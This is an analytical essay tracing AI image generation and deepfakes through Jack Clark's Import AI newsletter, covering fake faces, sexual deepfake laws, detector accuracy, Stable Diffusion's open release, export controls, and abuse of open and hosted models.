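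Clark was mainly concerned about how generated pictures would affect people's work. He expected them to disrupt stock photography first and other creative industries later, because media companies make little money and would welcome cheaper material. As a former journalist, he was not thrilled about what this would do to the pay of photographers, writers and editors, though he was curious to watch it happen. He also wondered when one of the 100 most popular websites would consist mostly of generated content.

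Surprisingly, he did not mention fake profiles, even though Clint Watts, who sat beside him on the House panel, had told the committee about a LinkedIn account that appeared to use a synthetic portrait for espionage. Deeptrace described that account, "Katie Jones", and another that posed as a Bloomberg journalist, apparently to get information from investors betting against Tesla. An account like this needs only one face, so a collection of 100,000 is of little use to a spy but more useful to somebody running a large network of fake accounts.

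In January 2020 Clark turned to deepfakes as entertainment. Reporters had found code for a face-swapping feature in the apps of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin. Users would photograph their faces from several angles, then put themselves into film scenes. TikTok denied that it planned to launch the feature and said it was removing the code. Snapchat had bought a company with similar technology.

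In *Import AI 179*, Clark told readers to prepare for their teenage children to make deepfakes. He expected a less scrupulous developer to offer the feature if TikTok didn't. He thought people who saw many harmless fakes might become more sceptical of malicious ones. That is plausible, but the same scepticism helps a politician deny a real video. Clark also recalled telling a journalist about 18 months earlier that "deepfake-making meme kids" could precede further malicious use. When the issue came out, people had been making pornographic deepfakes for more than two years.

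### Laws against sexual deepfakes

American lawmakers eventually acted on the kind of abuse Citron had described. The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

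The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Cole (2026), the journalist who had exposed DeepNude seven years earlier, reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a court sentenced him to 15 years in September. Strahler's crimes also included cyberstalking and obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is weak evidence of what someone would get for publishing a deepfake alone.

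Enforcement against platforms is newer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent warning letters, and in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which invites complaints about platforms that miss the deadline.

These rules cover people who publish images and sites that host them, so they might not have stopped DeepNude's creator from posting the code. Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. In July 2026, xAI sued to block the ban. Its chatbot Grok had become notorious for putting real people, including children, into swimwear. Masnick, in *nudify*, condemns such tools but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The dispute resembles the one over publication norms, because restricting a tool can also block harmless uses.

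### Detectors on newer fakes

Detection has also turned out to be harder than the early tests suggested. Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Their AUC was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older academic datasets.

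Better tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) tuned a simple open method to 81% accuracy on the same benchmark, close to the 82% of the best commercial detector. It still gets nearly one answer in five wrong, far too many for a platform checking millions of pictures a day.

Doermann warned the committee in 2019 that simple changes such as compression could destroy the evidence a detector relies on. Detectors still did worse on distorted images in *REALIS* (2026), a study of AI-image detection. Those trained on the study's own data had an average AUC of 0.87 on clean images but only 0.65 on distorted ones, and off-the-shelf detectors fell from 0.72 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

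In his policy section of issue 179, Matthew van der Merwe summarised more hopeful research on attack and defence, which argued that as both sides invest more, attackers often benefit first and defenders later. The research dealt with land invasions and cyberattacks, and its argument holds only if the defender can cover every line of attack and usually wins an even fight. Image detectors do not yet meet either condition, because a forger can pick a generator the detector was not trained on or distort the picture before posting it.

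## 2021–2023: from DALL-E to the open release of Stable Diffusion

Until 2021, a forger usually started from existing footage or from a generator that could make only one kind of picture, such as faces. DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, needed only a sentence of text. Axios illustrated its report on the launch with an image DALL-E made when asked for a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog. Nobody would mistake that image for a news photo, and OpenAI did not release the model.

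Its successors were much better. In the spring of 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and Google announced Imagen, diffusion models whose best pictures could pass for photographs. OpenAI gave people controlled access to DALL-E 2, with filters, while Google did not release Imagen. By the end of August, anyone could download a rival model called Stable Diffusion.

### What Clark wrote about DALL-E 2 and Imagen

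Clark put NVIDIA's fake faces in his headlines in 2017 and 2018. But in *Import AI* issues 290 to 299, which cover the spring and summer of 2022, he did not devote an item to the launch of either DALL-E 2 or Imagen. When he did mention these models, deception was not his main worry.

Clark said DALL-E and DALL-E 2 had inspired the story at the end of issue 292, in which a father makes up bedtime tales while a program illustrates them. Families who later lose their electricity discover how much they had come to rely on it. In issue 297, Clark mentioned DALL-E and Imagen when he covered Make-A-Scene, a Facebook system that generates images from text and a rough sketch. He called image generators "cultures in a bottle" because each developer decides what data to use and which terms to censor. He expected many of these models to reach the public and open another front in the culture war.

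In the next issue, Clark responded to David OReilly, an artist and game developer who had called DALL-E 2 a scam. OReilly objected that customers were paying a technology company for the product of a century of other people's work. This reminded Clark of early complaints about music sampling and collage. He suspected that many critics of AI were really criticising "technology under capitalism", and thought people would react very differently to DALL-E 2 if it were a free public service.

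Stable Diffusion soon provided a rough test of that. Its weights were free, and a class-action lawsuit on behalf of artists followed within five months. The test was rough because the company behind the model also sold pictures through a paid app. Still, the complaint was largely about copying artists' work without consent, which releasing the model for free does not address.

### Issue 300: academics first

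In *Import AI 300*, dated 22 August 2022, Clark introduced Stable Diffusion as a model like DALL-E 2 with fewer restrictions. Stability AI, the company launching it, was giving the weights to academics who applied and planned a public release soon. The company called this "an experiment in safe and community-driven publication". It released the model to everyone that same day.

Clark was struck by the computing power behind the model, which Stability AI said it had trained over the previous month on a cluster of 4,000 A100s, NVIDIA's high-end processors. Clark thought this put the company alongside some of the largest laboratories. The cluster's size probably made the model sound harder to build than it was. In *Import AI 328*, Clark (2023) gave the original training cost as around $300,000, a figure from Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque. The startup Mosaic ML had estimated that training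 such a model would take 79,000 processor-hours and cost $160,000, or about $2 an hour. At that rate, $300,000 buys roughly 150,000 hours, which 4,000 processors would complete in a day and a half, so Stability AI can have needed only a fraction of its cluster's month for this model.

The training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web. Covering its release in issue 290, Clark quoted its makers' warning that it was uncurated and could lead viewers to disturbing material. They advised against using it for finished industrial products. Stability AI's core dataset was a subset that a program had selected for beauty, based on ratings from people testing early versions of Stable Diffusion. This filtering may remove a lot of junk, but it does not check whether artists or the people in photographs agreed to the use of their images.

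Clark did not mention deepfakes or sexual images in the item. In 2018 he had criticised NVIDIA's researchers for leaving policy out of a paper about fake faces, and a year later he had used DeepNude to argue for new publication norms. Now a far more versatile generator was about to become public, and he wrote under "Why this matters" that the release would produce better evidence about opportunities and risks. It did, but Stability AI could not undo the release if the evidence turned out badly.

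### Did restrictions produce Stable Diffusion?

Clark attributed Stable Diffusion to what he called "libertarian AI". He argued that when developers restrict a model, they give other people a reason to build one without the restrictions. He considered Stable Diffusion "basically a natural consequence" of Google's refusal to release Imagen and OpenAI's filters on DALL-E 2, and added that markets generally work this way.

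Clark had made a similar argument in issue 294 that spring, when Facebook offered researchers the weights of OPT, a language model resembling GPT-3. He saw this as a direct reaction to companies that sold access to their models and kept the weights private. A clearer example came in February 2023, when Andrew Torba, chief executive of the right-wing social network Gab, reacted to other companies' filters by calling on Christians to build their own language models and proposing one without "hate speech" filters.

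The case that restrictions prompted Stable Diffusion is weaker, because much of the work came before DALL-E 2. Rombach and colleagues presented latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, in December 2021 and put trained models online. OpenAI did not announce DALL-E 2 until April 2022, so its filters cannot have prompted that research. LAION-5B was also available by about then. Clark noted in issue 318 that people at the video company Runway were among the original researchers on Stable Diffusion, although Stability AI got most of the credit. Restrictions may well explain why Stability AI paid for a big training run and advertised the result as open, but the method already existed, and academics don't need restrictions to prompt them to publish their methods and models.

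The original DALL-E had been closed since January 2021, so demand for an open equivalent could have built up before DALL-E 2. Even if Clark was entirely right, that wouldn't mean OpenAI's restrictions backfired. If OpenAI had published DALL-E 2's weights in April 2022, people would have had an unrestricted model then instead of in August. On Clark's account, the restrictions delayed such a model by about four and a half months, or 19 months counting from the first DALL-E, and that delay is useful if anybody uses it to prepare.

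Limiting access to academics gives developers even less control. Early in 2023 Facebook offered LLaMA, a stronger family of language models, to people who filled in a form. In a draft of issue 319, Clark bet $100 that the weights would be on a file-sharing network within six months. They appeared there in early March, before he had sent the issue out. In *Import AI 320*, Clark called this a "lab leak" and an "uncontrolled experiment". He also wrote that once people can run a model on a laptop, it is "basically 'game over'" for attempts to control it. By that standard, image models were already beyond control the previous August, when Stable Diffusion was released, but Clark reacted more calmly then.

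### Eshoo's letter and Stability AI's case

In a letter to the national security adviser and the head of the White House science office, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, called the release of Stable Diffusion unsafe. She wrote that, unlike DALL-E 2, the model was available to anyone without hard restrictions. People had misused it immediately, she wrote, and Stability AI "knew or should have known" that they would. She urged the officials to use any powers they had, "including export controls", against this and similar releases. Clark covered the letter in issue 304, and Vote Smart has republished it.

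Export controls would have been an awkward remedy. They can stop a company from sending something abroad or require a licence first, but people had already downloaded the weights by the time Eshoo wrote. A rule for future releases might have worked better, though only against developers within reach of American law, and Stability AI was a London company.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two closed AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which belong to Clark's company, Anthropic. Four members of Congress from both parties then asked the department to explain its legal authority and technical evaluations, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo. A company that runs its own models can comply with such an order by cutting off customers, but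 nobody can cut off the users of an open model.

Stability AI put its case to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, in *The Importance of Open Models for Transparency, Competition, and Resilience in AI* (Mostaque, 2023). It was not a reply to Eshoo, but the two positions are worth comparing. Transparency is probably the best of the three reasons in the title. Clark had conceded in the item on OPT that researchers with the weights could do many kinds of analysis that a company's service does not allow. Competition is a fair point too, because a small firm can build on a free model without asking a larger rival's permission.

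None of this addresses Eshoo's complaint. She objected to what people did with the model in its first weeks, and a transparent generator doesn't help a woman whose face ends up in a pornographic picture. Defenders of openness have to argue that the benefits outweigh that harm, or that the harm would have happened anyway. The second argument was stronger for Photoshop-style fakes, which people could already make, than for pictures that anyone could produce by the hundred.

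### Money and lawsuits

In October 2022, Clark reported in *Import AI 307* that Stability AI had raised $101 million, which he called a lot of money "for a company commoditizing itself". The company said that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed Stable Diffusion.

He placed Stability AI at "one extreme end of the spectrum" in the debate over releasing models, because it gave away the weights and planned to sell services on top of them. He took Eshoo's letter as a sign that this debate had reached politicians. He told readers to watch how the company did, but did not say whether he thought the company was right. He was blunter in the next item, about a group planning to release a language model trained with human feedback. He compared such models to a machine gun and ordinary language models to a pistol, and wrote that the potential for misuse grew accordingly. Language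 models seem to have worried him more than image models by this point.

Most of the trouble Clark reported for Stability AI in early 2023 was legal. In issue 315 he covered a class-action suit that the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick had filed against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. Butterick alleged that Stable Diffusion contained unauthorised copies of millions, possibly billions, of copyrighted images, and put the damage at about $5 billion even at $1 per image. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 316*, reported that the picture agency Getty Images had started proceedings against Stability AI in London. He thought such cases could set important precedents and took no side. Facebook was extending a deal to train models on Shutterstock's library, which Clark read as a way to avoid such disputes.

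He was more worried by the falling cost of training. Mosaic ML's estimate of $160,000 to train Stable Diffusion led him to write in issue 316 that sensible AI policy would be hard if anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars could train a meaningful model. By May 2023 Mosaic had trained a decent version from scratch for under $50,000, a sixth of Mostaque's figure for the original. These figures exclude the cost of inventing the method and collecting the data, but others had already paid for both and published the results. Even if Stability AI had kept its weights private, a small company could have made a substitute within a year.

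### "The 21st century is being delayed"

In the same issue, dated 30 January 2023, Clark also made the opposite complaint, that the "21st century is being delayed" because corporations were building incredible things and then deciding that the questions these raised were too big to be worth the risk. He wrote that the future was "locked up in a datacenter", where small groups experimented with it.

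The remark also fits the image generator Imagen well, but Clark was writing about MusicLM, a Google system that makes music from a written description and can also work from a hummed tune. Google had published impressive samples and said it had no plans to release the model. Clark thought Google was afraid to tackle what such systems might do to culture, and added "as it should be".

In the same issue, Clark worried that cheap training would put image models beyond anyone's control and that companies were keeping music models from the public. His dislike of letting companies decide whether to release models, whichever way they decided, partly reconciles the two complaints. He wondered how AI might develop if publicly funded research collectives built and deployed the models instead, and had expressed a similar view in his reply to OReilly. But a public laboratory would still have to choose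 between publishing its weights and running a filtered service, and he did not say which it should do.

### Reality collapse and the Pentagon picture

Clark made his broadest forecast about generated media in autumn 2022, in *Import AI 304* (Clark, 2022), which covered Make-A-Video, a Facebook system that produces short videos from text. The system learned what things look like from captioned pictures and learned how they move from uncaptioned videos, so Facebook did not need a large collection of captioned video. Clark called the results "delightful and terrifying" and told readers to prepare for "reality collapse". He predicted that people would generate their own realities in text, video and music, and that everyone would lose "a further grip on any sense of a shared reality".

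The best-known fake news picture of 2023 spread on Twitter on 22 May. It showed black smoke rising beside a building, supposedly near the Pentagon. Accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. American share prices dipped for a few minutes. The local fire department said there had been no explosion, and prices recovered.

This is close to Clark's 2017 forecast. He was right about the subject and the falling cost, but the picture did not start the "visceral" era he had thought possible. It failed quickly because it showed a busy public place where thousands of people could see that nothing was burning. A fake of a private meeting would be harder to disprove, and a fake of a private person's body would be even harder.

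The picture also isn't good evidence against open release. Nobody has publicly established which program made it, and a company's filter might well have allowed the request, since film-makers and game designers have ordinary reasons to want smoke next to an office block. Twitter's badges probably did as much to mislead people as the picture itself, because they made an impostor look like a news agency.

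Clark's prediction about video was more accurate. At the end of 2023, when Stability AI released the weights of Stable Video Diffusion for non-commercial use, he wrote in *Import AI 352* that 2024 would probably be for video what 2022 had been for images. OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it that December, so his timing was about right.

### Abuse of open models and company services

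Company-run services were abused too, which suggests that openness was not the main cause of abuse. Clark (2023) reported in *Import AI 317* that anonymous users made malicious recordings with a voice-cloning program after the startup ElevenLabs offered free access to it. The program could clone a voice from 60 seconds of audio. Clark filed this under "why we can't have nice things" and observed that open research was giving the public abilities that once required expensive secret programmes.

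ElevenLabs responded by introducing a paid tier, tracing harmful recordings to the accounts that had made them, and banning the users. It could do this because it controlled access to its model, though such control helps only if the company is willing to use it. Stability AI could not have traced or banned people running Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

The swimwear pictures from xAI's Grok show what happens when a company is lax. Users could make them without any weights by asking a chatbot attached to a large social network, which is easier than installing Stable Diffusion and gives the pictures an audience. But because xAI controls Grok, it can change what Grok will do, and a court or regulator can order it to.

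James Strahler, the Ohio man convicted under the Take It Down Act, had so many AI platforms and models on his phone that he could switch to another whenever one refused a request. The Justice Department's count of these doesn't show how much open release contributed, because a website may run a company's own model or one its owner downloaded for free. Private use of open weights is even harder to count because it leaves no record with any company. Published cases will therefore tend to make services look worse than downloaded models, even if downloaded models do as much harm.
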